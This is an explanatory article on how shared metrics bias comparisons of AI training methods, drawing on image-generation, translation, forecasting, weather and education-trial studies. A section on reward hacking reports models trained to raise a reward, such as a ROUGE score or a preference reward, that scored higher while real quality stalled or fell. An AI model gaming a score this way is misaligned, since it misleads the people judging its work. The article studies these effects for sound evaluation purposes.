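# Comparing AI training methods when the test metric matches one method's training objective

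## How a test can favour the method trained on it

Researchers usually compare AI training methods by scoring the resulting models on a common test. Often, developers have trained one of the models to raise its score on that test, or have used data or models that also went into the test, which makes the results harder to interpret. A metric that overlaps with one method's training in this way is a shared metric, and part of that method's lead may come from the overlap rather than from producing a better model. The problem arises in image generation, translation, summarisation and chatbot evaluation. Researchers disagree about how serious it is and what to do about it.

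GenEval, an automatic test for image generators, is a simple example. Software detects the objects in a generated picture and checks whether their number, positions and attributes match the text prompt. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) describes an image model that scored 0.87 on GenEval after 400 GPU hours of training on it. The paper counts this as a win over GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that scored 0.84 and had no such training run in the comparison. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) reports a later score of 0.95 for a model that scored 0.63 before training on the test.

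A model that scores 0.87 may well draw what people ask for more reliably than GPT-4o, but it may also have learned to place objects where the detector finds them easily, which would raise the score too. *Flow-GRPO* (2025), an earlier paper in the same line of work, reports that image quality and preference scores on a separate set of prompts held steady while its model's GenEval score rose above GPT-4o's. This suggests that training did not raise the score at the expense of everything else, but it doesn't show how much of a lead over GPT-4o reflects better pictures.

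### Objectives, rewards and judges

A method's training objective is the quantity it is designed to increase, whether by training, tuning or filtering. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs. Each output receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely.

Some rewards come from a fixed rule, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. Open-ended work has no such rule, so researchers use another model to score it. A reward model learns from preference data (records of which of two outputs people liked better) and then scores new outputs. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare pictures from two models without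 knowing which model made which. Researchers can also use a judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs.

Best-of-n selection raises a score without any training. A model produces n outputs for the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score on a metric.

### A score as quality plus error

The measured score M of an output is the sum of its quality Q, meaning whatever the researchers actually care about, and an error E, meaning everything else that moves the score:

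M = Q + E

For the average scores of two methods A and B, it follows that

M(A) − M(B) = (Q(A) − Q(B)) + (E(A) − E(B))

The measured gap is the gap in quality plus the gap in error. Over many test items, random error averages out to about the same value for both methods, so the gap in error shrinks towards zero. But an algorithm trained to raise the metric M will raise it through the error E as well as the quality Q, so the trained method's average error stays higher however many items the test has. A larger test makes the measured gap more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

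The shared error is the part of a metric's error that also appears in a method's training objective. An independent measure is one whose errors are unrelated to the training objective of any method being compared.

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the error gap. They studied inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. They had a model, BrushNet, produce 16 candidates for each prompt, used a scorer to pick the best and the worst, and trained the model towards the best and away from the worst. They repeated this from the same starting model with different scorers, keeping the other training settings the same. Two of the scorers, HPSv2 and PickScore, are reward models trained on human choices between images. They used GPT-4 as an outside grader. The results on BrushBench, an inpainting test, were as follows.

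| Scorer that picked the training pairs | HPSv2 | PickScore | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BrushNet before training) | 27.509 | 22.133 | 79.391 |
| HPSv2 | 27.818 (shared) | 22.137 | 79.914 |
| PickScore | 27.322 | 22.254 (shared) | 82.726 |

Each trained model beats the other on the scorer it was trained with. On HPSv2, the model trained with PickScore scores below the original BrushNet, but GPT-4 rated it the highest of the three. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to style, because HPSv2 gives high scores to bright light, dense detail and vivid colour, and training with it made BrushNet's already vivid pictures too vivid.

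The same experiment gave a different result on FLUX.1 Fill, a model that produces plainer pictures. There, the version trained with HPSv2 beat the version trained with PickScore on HPSv2, on PickScore and in GPT-4's judgments. So a metric used for both training and testing can still rank the better method higher. GPT-4 also makes errors as a judge, and its scores do not measure Q directly.

### What a metric and a training objective can share

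Overlap between the test metric and a method's training objective can affect scores in three ways. Developers can use the metric to select outputs at test time, to reward the model during training, or to choose which examples it learns from. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), a paper on machine translation, calls this overlap "metric interference" and reports that selecting outputs distorted scores more than filtering training data did.

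The most obvious overlap is using the same metric in training and testing. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o graded each answer during training on factual questions with the template of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and the grade became the reward. The same version of GPT-4o then used the same template to grade the finished model on SimpleQA. The paper also reports a second test, AA-Omniscience, judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *RLearner-LLM* (2026), the overlap is in the training data. A small model that checks whether one statement follows from another scored the pairs of answers used for training and also produced the reported result. The paper lists this "circular-evaluation risk" among its limitations. It adds comparisons by a judge from another model family, and says that confirming the gaps of one to three points between its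 configurations would require a larger checking model that was not used in training.

Two metrics can also differ but come from the same data or labels. Ban and colleagues used their reward model, built from Arena votes, to train image generators, then entered the generators on Arena for new votes from people who could not see which model they were rating. Their version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 rating points higher than the original. Such votes are a far stronger check than a second run of the reward model. But if Arena's users have tastes that other people lack, the reward model learned those tastes, training passed them on to the generator, and the generator gained votes for matching them. This counts as an error if the generator is meant to satisfy people other than Arena's users.

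Metrics that share no data can still reward the same features. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested metrics that imitate human preference for images and found that, for most prompts, the score rose with colour saturation. A method that learned from one such metric to saturate its pictures would therefore score higher on the others too. *Guidance Matters* also shows that HPSv2 scores rise with the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, so a researcher can get the same advantage without training, by tuning that setting or selecting outputs by score.

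The judge used in the test can come from the same model family as the source of the reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained policies with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, and graded all of them with GPT-OSS-120B. Only the policies trained under GPT-OSS-20B were therefore graded by a larger model from the same family as their training judge. Related models tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same wrong answer itself, and so overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. Model family is only a rough guide to this problem, though. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges' scores rose with the similarity between the judge and the judged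 model across all families, with an average correlation of 0.84, and that a relation remained after controlling for accuracy. The overlap can arise through the reward, when a model related to the judge supplies it, or through the data, when a related model wrote or chose the training examples. Researchers call the second case preference leakage.

Training can teach the answer format that a test expects. In *RAVEC* (2026), the reward for answering questions about images is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times the validity of the format. If a test reads answers only in that format, it can mark a correct answer wrong when the model lacks this training. *RAVEC* compares six methods under the same training settings, so any such advantage should largely cancel out among them, but not in a comparison with a model outside that group.

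### An illustrative example with 16 candidates

This example uses a simple probability model, not experimental data. Suppose that each output's quality Q and error E are drawn independently from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The metric is M = Q + E. One method draws 16 candidates for every prompt and keeps the one with the highest M.

The variances of Q and E add up to 2, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.766. The selected output therefore has an average M of 1.766 × 1.414, or about 2.50, compared with 0 for an unselected output.

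How much of that 2.50 is quality follows from a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for a measured score that equals true reward plus independent normal noise. With all averages at zero, it reads

expected Q, given M = M × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

Both variances are 1, so the fraction is one half. Selection has raised quality by 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error, which averages zero over all candidates but not over the selected ones.

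Suppose a researcher checks the result with a second metric, M′ = Q + E′, which played no part in the selection. Its error E′ has the same spread as E and a correlation of 0.5 with it. The selected outputs then have an average E′ of 0.5 × 1.25, or about 0.62, and M′ rises by 1.87. A rival method that never uses M adds 1.5 to true quality and leaves the average error unchanged.

| Average gain | True quality | Metric M | Second metric, error correlation 0.5 | Second metric, error correlation 0 |
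|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 by M | 1.25 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| Rival method | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The rival is better but loses on both M and the correlated second metric. It ranks first only on the metric with unrelated errors. With these numbers, a correlation above about 0.2, well short of 0.5, is enough to make the ranking wrong.

With a more accurate metric, selection could produce better quality than the rival. If E had a quarter of the variance of Q, four fifths of the selected gain would be quality. Selection would then add 1.58 to quality and beat the rival by 0.08, though the metric would still overstate that lead as 0.47.

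A correlation of 0.5 between two evaluators' errors is plausible. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two answers on pairs with a known correct choice. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Between leading commercial models and small open-weight ones, the correlation was only 0.07, which would be low enough to put the rival first in the example. These correlations are for right and wrong verdicts on pairs, while the example concerns errors in a numerical score, so they show that shared error is common but not how large it is for any particular metric.

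Many papers report metrics that they kept out of training. For example, *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) trained image models for GenEval, text rendering and PickScore, and also reported four image metrics that it had not used in training and describes as independent. Keeping a metric out of training removes the direct overlap, but the metrics' errors can still be related, as the 1.87 in the table shows.

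### How this differs from contamination and reward hacking

Test-data contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, so that the model can recall them. New questions solve this problem, but not the problem of using the same metric for training and testing, because the scorer's errors affect new outputs as much as old ones. No model was trained in the 16-candidate example, so contamination cannot explain its result.

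*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after excluding those whose answers might have leaked into training, so the models shared errors that leaked answers do not explain.

Reward hacking is the exploitation of flaws in a reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) treat a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise. They define hacking as training that raises the expected bias while the expected true reward stays flat or falls. Ban and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained an image generator on a preference reward alone. The reward kept rising, but picture quality soon levelled off and then declined. In an older case,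 *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) used reinforcement learning to raise a summarisation model's score on ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores in the experiment, but human raters who did not know which model wrote each summary found its summaries the least readable. They found the summaries from a model trained on a mixture of ROUGE and the ordinary objective the most readable, so ROUGE was useful in training even though it was a poor final measure of quality.

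The 16-candidate example contains no hacking by Wang and colleagues' definition, because true quality rises by 1.25. Gao and colleagues point out that quality always rises with the measured score under independent normal noise, so such noise cannot explain their own experiments, in which quality first rose and then fell. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the point to normal errors that may depend on quality. As long as quality varies more than the error does, raising the metric also raises quality, a situation the paper calls benign. That is true for someone who wants a better model, but the metric can still give the wrong answer about which of two methods is better, and inspecting the outputs for garbled text or empty flattery would not reveal the mistake.

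### Three views of a shared metric

Researchers take three positions, which differ in how they treat the error term in the equation for the measured gap. Some hold that a shared metric is fair when the metric is the goal. If a customer wants pictures that pass GenEval's checks, M and Q are the same, the error term disappears, and a higher score from training on GenEval is a real improvement. Others hold that the outcome must be independent of every method compared, so that no method's training could have raised the error term. A third group keeps the shared metric and tries to reduce the error gap, either by giving every model the same preparation for the test or by estimating the advantage and subtracting it.

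These views part on four questions:

- Is the metric the goal, or does it stand in for something else?
- Does a lead survive a change of measure, as the lead of HPSv2 training did with FLUX.1 Fill and did not with BrushNet?
- How unrelated must an evaluator be, when judges from competing companies make many of the same mistakes?
- Does a neutral measure exist at all for the task in hand, or does every available measure lean towards one of the methods?

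## The view that a shared metric is fair when the metric is the goal

People who hold this view argue that if users want a metric to be high, the method trained for it deserves to win, and a rival trained for something else solves a different problem. They consider the comparison fair even though the test matches one method's training objective, because the rival's developers could have trained for the same metric. Statisticians have developed this argument most fully for forecasting.

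### Why the best forecast depends on the metric

A point forecast is a single number, such as a prediction of tomorrow's sales. A scoring function turns a forecast x and the actual outcome y into a penalty, and researchers average the penalty over many cases. Two common choices are the squared error, (x − y)², and the absolute error, |x − y|.

Suppose a shop sells 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 units of a spare part over five days. Two forecasters know these numbers but not their order, so each gives the same forecast every day. One forecasts the mean, 2, and the other the median, 0.

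| Daily forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (mean) | (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 64) / 5 = 16 | (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 8) / 5 = 3.2 |
| 0 (median) | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 5 = 20 | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 10) / 5 = 2 |

For any set of outcomes, the mean minimizes average squared error and the median minimizes average absolute error. The average squared error of a forecast x equals the variance of the outcomes plus (x − mean)². The variance here is 16, and forecasting 0 adds 2², or 4. With absolute error, whether a small change in the forecast reduces the error depends only on how many outcomes lie on each side. Raising the forecast from 0 to 1 moves it away from four outcomes and towards one, which adds 3 to the total error. The total is lowest at the median, where half the outcomes lie on each side.

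The two forecasters know the same things, so which one is better depends on what the shop needs. If it needs the right stock for the whole week, the mean is useful, because five forecasts of 2 add up to the 10 parts sold. If it pays a fixed cost for every unit of error each day, the median is cheaper.

Kolassa made this argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives figures for a product whose demand follows a skewed gamma distribution (shape 2, scale 1). The best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.678 for absolute error and 0.693 for absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the outcome. The 2022 commentary adds that a company's goals can conflict. For two such products with independent demand, the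 forecasts with the lowest percentage error add up to 1.386, but the best forecast of combined sales on that measure is 2.674. A company therefore cannot have forecasts that both add up across products and have the lowest percentage error at every level.

### Telling forecasters the metric in advance

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, uses a simulation to show what happens when nobody states the goal. Three forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset on 100,000 successive days. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true mean for each day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows and also knows the scoring function in advance. In the table, relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast, and lower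 is better for every score.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the day ahead, narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist beats the statistician on relative error. Mr. Bayes matches or beats everyone on every measure by changing his forecast to suit each one. He forecasts 0.455 times the day's mean for absolute error and 2.366 times the mean for relative error. These results strongly support the view. When the forecasters did not know the metric, their scores depended partly on whether they happened to be aiming at it. Once a skilled forecaster could aim at it, no one scored better than he did.

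Gneiting concludes that an organiser should do one of two things. The first is to disclose the scoring function before anyone makes a forecast. The other is to name the target, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and to score forecasts with a function that is consistent for that target. A scoring function is consistent for a target if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something else:

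expected S(t, Y) ≤ expected S(x, Y) for every forecast x

Here Y is the uncertain outcome and t is the target value of the forecaster's probability distribution for Y. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median.

If a competition uses several metrics with different targets, Gneiting recommends letting participants submit a separate forecast for each. His example is the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates on five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error, although no single set of estimates could minimise both.

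The same rule would change many comparisons of AI training methods. Researchers would train a version of each model for the test metric, instead of testing a model trained on that metric against one trained on something else. Some go further and accept training on the test task itself, as long as every model gets it.

Some forecasting researchers doubt that matching the training objective to the test metric matters much. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, argued that people use a single forecast for too many purposes to make matching practical, and that there was little evidence that matching would change how methods compare. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, also found that error measures differed only slightly in how they ranked forecasting methods. If that holds generally, a shared metric gives little advantage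 to the method trained on it.

How far this view holds depends on how the outcomes are distributed. When they are symmetric around their average, the mean and median are the same, so a method trained to predict one also does well when scored on the other. Daily sales of a single product in a single shop are usually not symmetric, as noted in the 2022 commentary. These studies also do not cover learned metrics such as reward models, whose scores an algorithm can raise in ways unrelated to forecasting error.

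### Minimum error rate training in translation

Engineers in machine translation treated a mismatch between training and testing as a defect to remove. Statistical translation systems of the early 2000s produced many candidate translations of a sentence and scored each with a weighted sum of features, such as how fluent it looked and how well its phrases matched the source. Developers usually set the weights by maximum likelihood or a similar criterion, which was only loosely related to the test metric. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed setting them to optimize the test metric on a sample of sentences with known translations.

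The metric changes only when a different candidate ranks first, so small changes to the weights usually have no effect on it and ordinary gradient methods do not work. Och's algorithm searches along one direction at a time. Each candidate's score changes linearly along that direction, so the algorithm can calculate every point at which the top candidate changes. It computes the metric for each interval between those points, moves to the interval with the best result, and then tries another direction. Och found that systems often did significantly better when training took the final metric into account. The approach spread widely, and Neubig and Watanabe's *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* describes tuning for measured accuracy as a fundamental part of virtually all statistical translation systems of its time.

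Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tested the idea by tuning the same system for different metrics and scoring every version on all of them. BLEU counts word sequences that a translation shares with human reference translations. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms. TER counts the edits needed to turn the output into a reference, so a lower score is better.

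| Metric used in tuning | BLEU | METEOR | TER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.80 (shared) | 43.29 | 76.75 |
| METEOR | 30.04 | 44.68 (shared) | 84.74 |
| TER | 28.81 | 38.65 | 71.33 (shared) |

Each version does best on the metric it was tuned for, much as the mean and median forecasts do. But the training and test metrics do not have to match exactly. The BLEU column uses sequences of up to four words, and a version tuned for sequences of up to three scored higher on it, at 32.52. Cer and colleagues found that the best metric to train on was generally of the same type as the test metric, but usually not identical to it.

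### The same argument for language models

Recent research on reasoning models repeats Och's argument with a different metric. Reinforcement learning normally raises the average reward of a single answer, but researchers often test models on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, call this a mismatch and illustrate it with two policies. Policy A has an average reward of 6, both for one answer and for the better of two. Policy B averages 5 for one answer but 7.5 for the better of two, as it would if each answer were equally likely to score 0 or 10. Ordinary training would therefore favor A, even though B scores higher when the better of two answers counts.

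Their method trains on pass@k directly. If w is the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, each correct answer receives the weight

k(1 − w)^(k − 1)

With k = 10, a prompt the model solves half the time gets a weight of about 0.02, because ten attempts will almost certainly include a correct one already. A prompt it solves 5% of the time gets a weight of about 6.3. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. Zhang and colleagues report the best results when training and testing use the same k.

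The value of this lead depends on how people use the model. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) justifies the metric by describing users who prompt a model several times and look for an answer that works. This fits a programmer who can run tests on each attempt, but someone who asks a medical question and reads one answer needs a model with a high pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct.

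Improving pass@1 can conflict with improving pass@k. In *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models trained for pass@1 on programming problems did best on pass@1, but their pass@8 fell as training went on. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), however, reports a case where training for pass@k also raised pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflict. All prompts share the same model parameters, so an update that helps with the prompts that pass@k training emphasises can make the model worse on others.

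### When the metric stands in for something else

The argument for sharing a metric holds only if the metric defines success and every method compared was able to optimize for it. A game score can define success, and so can squared error when a contract pays by it, but most metrics for AI outputs are substitutes for something harder to measure.

A metric that stands in for the real goal can fail badly even when every forecaster knows it in advance, as absolute percentage error shows. In Gneiting's simulation, a forecaster minimises this error by forecasting almost zero. Mr. Bayes, who forecasts 0.0000000001 every day, scores 1.00, while the statistician, who forecasts the true mean, scores about 258,000. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007, between 44 and 52% of responding businesses used this measure, though presumably none of them wanted forecasts of zero. A forecaster who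 trained on it would win a fair contest but be of no use to the company, and Gneiting advises businesses to reconsider using it.

Translation metrics fail less dramatically. Cer and colleagues tested Och's assumption that better evaluation measures lead directly to better translations. They asked people to compare outputs for 200 sentences. Earlier studies had found that TER and its successor TERp agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did. But for Chinese, people preferred the version tuned for BLEU to the one tuned for TERp in 57.5% of comparisons. For Arabic, there was no real difference. A metric can therefore agree well with human judgments of systems that were not tuned for it and still be a poor target for training. If the goal is translations that readers prefer, a higher score on the tuned metric does not show which system is better.

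### When only one method could train on the metric

In weather forecasting, competing methods don't have an equal opportunity to train for the test metric. AI weather models learn from past data, and developers often train them to minimise squared error. Physics-based models calculate the weather from physical laws and have no such training objective. Researchers nevertheless often compare the two on root mean squared error. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) write that this "arguably unfairly favours" the AI models.

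Gneiting himself later made an exception for this case. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) still call naming the metric in advance "principally superior", except where it puts competitors on unequal footings. They convert every model's forecasts into probability distributions with the same statistical procedure and then score the distributions. In a simulation, three forecasts used the same information but predicted the mean, the median and the 90% quantile, and each won on a different ordinary metric. After the conversion, all three scored 3.52.

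On real forecasts, the procedure still ranked the AI model GraphCast above the leading European physics-based model for air pressure, temperature and wind, at every range from one to ten days, when both started from the same data. Biegert and colleagues found that AI models also led in most settings for extreme weather. So GraphCast's lead did not come only from training on the test metric. Another AI model, Pangu-Weather, did worse than the physics-based model on temperature in the same comparison.

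A defender of the shared metric could reply that the ability to train on squared error is a strength of AI models, and that users who want low squared error should benefit from it. That is a good reason to choose an AI forecast over a raw physics-based one. But as Gneiting and colleagues point out, weather services normally correct physics-based forecasts statistically before releasing them, so a comparison with the raw output leaves out a correction that users would get.

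The GenEval comparison described earlier has a similar gap, because only the winning model was trained on the test. To credit the training method with the lead over GPT-4o, one would first have to train GPT-4o on the test too.

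## The view that the outcome must be independent of every method compared

Instead of training GPT-4o on GenEval, a researcher could leave both models as they are and change the test. People who take this view argue that a comparison is fair only if the outcome measure gives no method an advantage from the start. Some machine translation researchers reject any reuse of a training metric for evaluation. Education researchers have made the argument most explicitly and have measured how much the choice of test matters. They often meet the problem because many school trials compare a new programme with ordinary lessons using a test that the programme's developers or evaluators wrote.

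### Tests of content that only one group learned

Education trials report their results as effect sizes, which put different tests on a common scale:

effect size = (average score of the programme group − average score of the control group) / standard deviation of scores within the groups

If the programme group averages 75 marks, the control group averages 70 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is +0.5. If scores are normally distributed, the average pupil in the programme scores higher than about 69% of the control group.

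Slavin and Madden, in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, call a test treatment-inherent if it covers content that teachers taught to the experimental group but not to the control group. A test is treatment-independent if it covers content that both groups' teachers emphasised equally. In one of their examples, pupils who take a Latin course will do far better on a Latin test than pupils who don't, but this shows only that they learned something from their lessons, not that Latin is worth teaching or that the course is a good way to teach it. A test of English vocabulary would be fair to both groups, and a gain on it would give schools a reason to offer Latin. Slavin and Madden imagine an effect size of +2.0 on the Latin test and 0.00 on the vocabulary test. A reviewer of vocabulary programmes who averaged the two would report +1.0 for a course that had no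 effect on English vocabulary.

Trials of teaching methods mostly avoid this problem. If both groups study the same algebra and only one works in small teams, any sound algebra test is fair, even one the experimenter wrote. But a standardised test from an outside publisher can be treatment-inherent. If a programme teaches algebra to sixth graders, a standardised algebra test gives those pupils an advantage over classes that have not started the subject. Slavin and Madden also count a test as treatment-inherent when the experimental group has had extensive practice with an unusual answer format. The format reward in *RAVEC* could give a trained model a similar advantage.

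### How far the two kinds of test disagree

The What Works Clearinghouse is a US government service that reviews trials of school programmes and rates the evidence for each one. Slavin and Madden went through the studies it had accepted by February 2008 in beginning reading and in elementary and middle school mathematics. They picked out every study with at least one treatment-inherent test and averaged the effect sizes the Clearinghouse had calculated.

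| Subject | Studies | Treatment-inherent tests | Treatment-independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | +0.51 | +0.06 |
| Mathematics | 7 | +0.45 | −0.03 |

The gap was about the same in the studies that reported both kinds of result. In reading, the effect was +0.52 on treatment-inherent tests and +0.06 on independent ones, and in mathematics it was +0.43 and −0.03. In three of the five mathematics studies with both, the programme group did better than the control group on the treatment-inherent tests and worse on the independent ones. These comparisons are the most convincing because the pupils, teachers and programme were the same and only the test changed.

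Seventeen studies is a small sample, though, and Slavin and Madden did the sorting themselves. Slavin also wrote reviews for the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a competing series that excludes treatment-inherent tests. One result also lowers the reading average on independent tests considerably. Without it, the average would be nearly +0.2, which would still leave a gap of about 0.3.

That result comes from a trial of Daisy Quest, a computer program that teaches young children to hear the separate sounds in words. One group used Daisy Quest, another learned the same skills from a teacher, and a third used mathematics and drawing software and was not taught these skills. All three groups took the same tests, which were specific to Daisy Quest's content. The Daisy Quest group scored 0.85 higher than the untaught group but 0.46 lower than the teacher's group. Slavin and Madden therefore class the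 tests as treatment-inherent in the comparison with the untaught group and treatment-independent in the comparison with the teacher's group. Anyone who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that the software worked very well. The Clearinghouse gave Daisy Quest its highest rating, mostly on results from treatment-inherent tests.

Later analyses with more studies found a similar pattern. A HuffPost article reports that Marta Pellegrini, of the University of Florence, compared outcomes in every reading and mathematics study the Clearinghouse had accepted. The average effect size was +0.52 on tests made by researchers or developers and +0.19 on independent tests.

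### The Clearinghouse's rule against over-aligned outcomes

The Clearinghouse's leaders at first resisted a sharp division, arguing that tests lie on a continuum from loosely to closely aligned with a programme and that nobody can say exactly where a test becomes unfair. Slavin and Madden replied that their rules were usually easy to apply, and that reviewers already settle other kinds of hard cases by discussion.

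The What Works Clearinghouse's current handbook, version 5.0, requires that an outcome measure is "not overaligned with the intervention". A measure breaks this rule if it gives one group an unfair advantage, for example by using vocabulary or reading passages that only the programme group saw during the trial. It can also break the rule if one group is more familiar with the test format. To pass the review, a study needs at least one eligible outcome that meets this rule and three others, on validity, reliability and consistent data collection.

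The handbook makes an exception for material that somebody has to teach. Children cannot recite the alphabet unless they have learned it, so it accepts a test of the alphabet even if only one group had lessons in it. Slavin and Madden would exclude that result because the control group had none. The Clearinghouse asks whether pupils learned something educationally relevant, and a school that has no alphabet lessons might reasonably use its answer. A school choosing between two ways of teaching the alphabet needs to know whether the programme taught it better than an alternative, which is the question Slavin and Madden ask.

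The Clearinghouse also applies a simpler criterion, based on who made the test. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) allows only results from independent measures to count as main findings in literacy, mathematics and general achievement, and it bases programme ratings only on main findings. A measure is not independent if the programme's developers made it, or if the study's authors made it and no separate research team has used it. A developer's test counts as independent in a trial of another developer's programme.

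It is easier to check who wrote a test than how closely it matches what one method teaches, but authorship is only a rough guide to fairness. An outside publisher's algebra test still favours pupils who have studied algebra. Authorship would be an even weaker guide in AI evaluation, because AI judges from different companies often make the same errors.

### Why researchers' own tests show larger effects

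Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) used the Clearinghouse's data to examine whether studies with home-made tests find larger effects because they are worse studies or test programmes under easier conditions. Their sample contained 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to a summary by the education site EdCentral. They divided independent tests into broad ones, which cover a whole subject, and narrow ones, which cover part of it, and divided the others into those made by developers and those made by researchers. Effects were larger on the tests that were not independent, and differences in study quality, in how faithfully schools delivered the programmes, or in the pupils did not explain the gap. Wolf and Harbatkin concluded that the two kinds of test overlap only slightly in what they measure.

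Other researchers have looked at individual test questions to find out where the extra effect comes from. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, separate a programme's effect on the skill itself from its effect on particular questions. In the simplest version of their model, a group's expected score on question i is

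aᵢ × (the group's average skill) + bᵢ + cᵢ

Here aᵢ is how strongly the question depends on the skill, bᵢ is how easy the question is, and cᵢ is an extra gain on that question that only the programme group receives. If the programme raises the skill, pupils should also do better on other tests of it. The extra gains cᵢ apply only to these questions, so they are part of the error E in M = Q + E.

In an invented example, a test has ten questions. Eight show an effect of 0.1, and the two that use words from the programme's workbook show an effect of 1.1, so the ordinary average is 0.3. Halpin and Gilbert compare this average with a robust estimate, which gives little or no weight to questions whose effects lie far from the rest and would be about 0.1 here. They applied the method to 34 datasets from 22 trials. Effects were 0.30 standard deviations larger on researchers' own tests than on independent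 ones, and the gap fell to 0.16 once they controlled for the distance between the two estimates. That would mean item-specific effects explain about half of the gap. But the distance is calculated from the reported effect itself, so the two are bound to be related to some extent, and five of the 11 independent outcomes came from a single study.

In a later analysis, individual questions explained much less of the gap in effect sizes between researchers' tests and independent ones. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, used 54 effect sizes from 32 studies to measure how much the programme's effect varied from question to question. The effect varied about twice as much on researchers' tests as on independent ones, and tests with more variation showed larger overall effects. Yet controlling for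 this variation reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12, or about 15%. In their 2024 version, which used 45 effect sizes, controlling for item characteristics had reduced it from 0.24 to 0.15, or more than a third.

A project poster by Halpin, *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, gives a much higher share, 68%. The estimates range from 15% to 68%, depending on the sample and on how the researchers measure item-specific effects. Most of Gilbert and Soland's comparisons are between different studies, so other differences among the trials could affect both the size of the gap and the share explained. Wolf and Harbatkin found a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 within the same study.

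Even a perfect analysis of individual questions would miss some unfair tests. If every question comes from the programme's workbook, all of them may show a similar extra gain, so no question stands out and the gain looks just like an improvement in the skill. Halpin and Gilbert's proof that their robust estimate works applies only when fewer than half of the questions have item-specific effects. An outlier also does not always have an obvious cause. In one vocabulary trial that Gilbert and Soland discuss, the word "settle" showed an effect of more than 3 standard deviations, against an average of about 0.5, although the trial's researchers reported that the programme had not directly taught it.

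### When an independent test misses real learning

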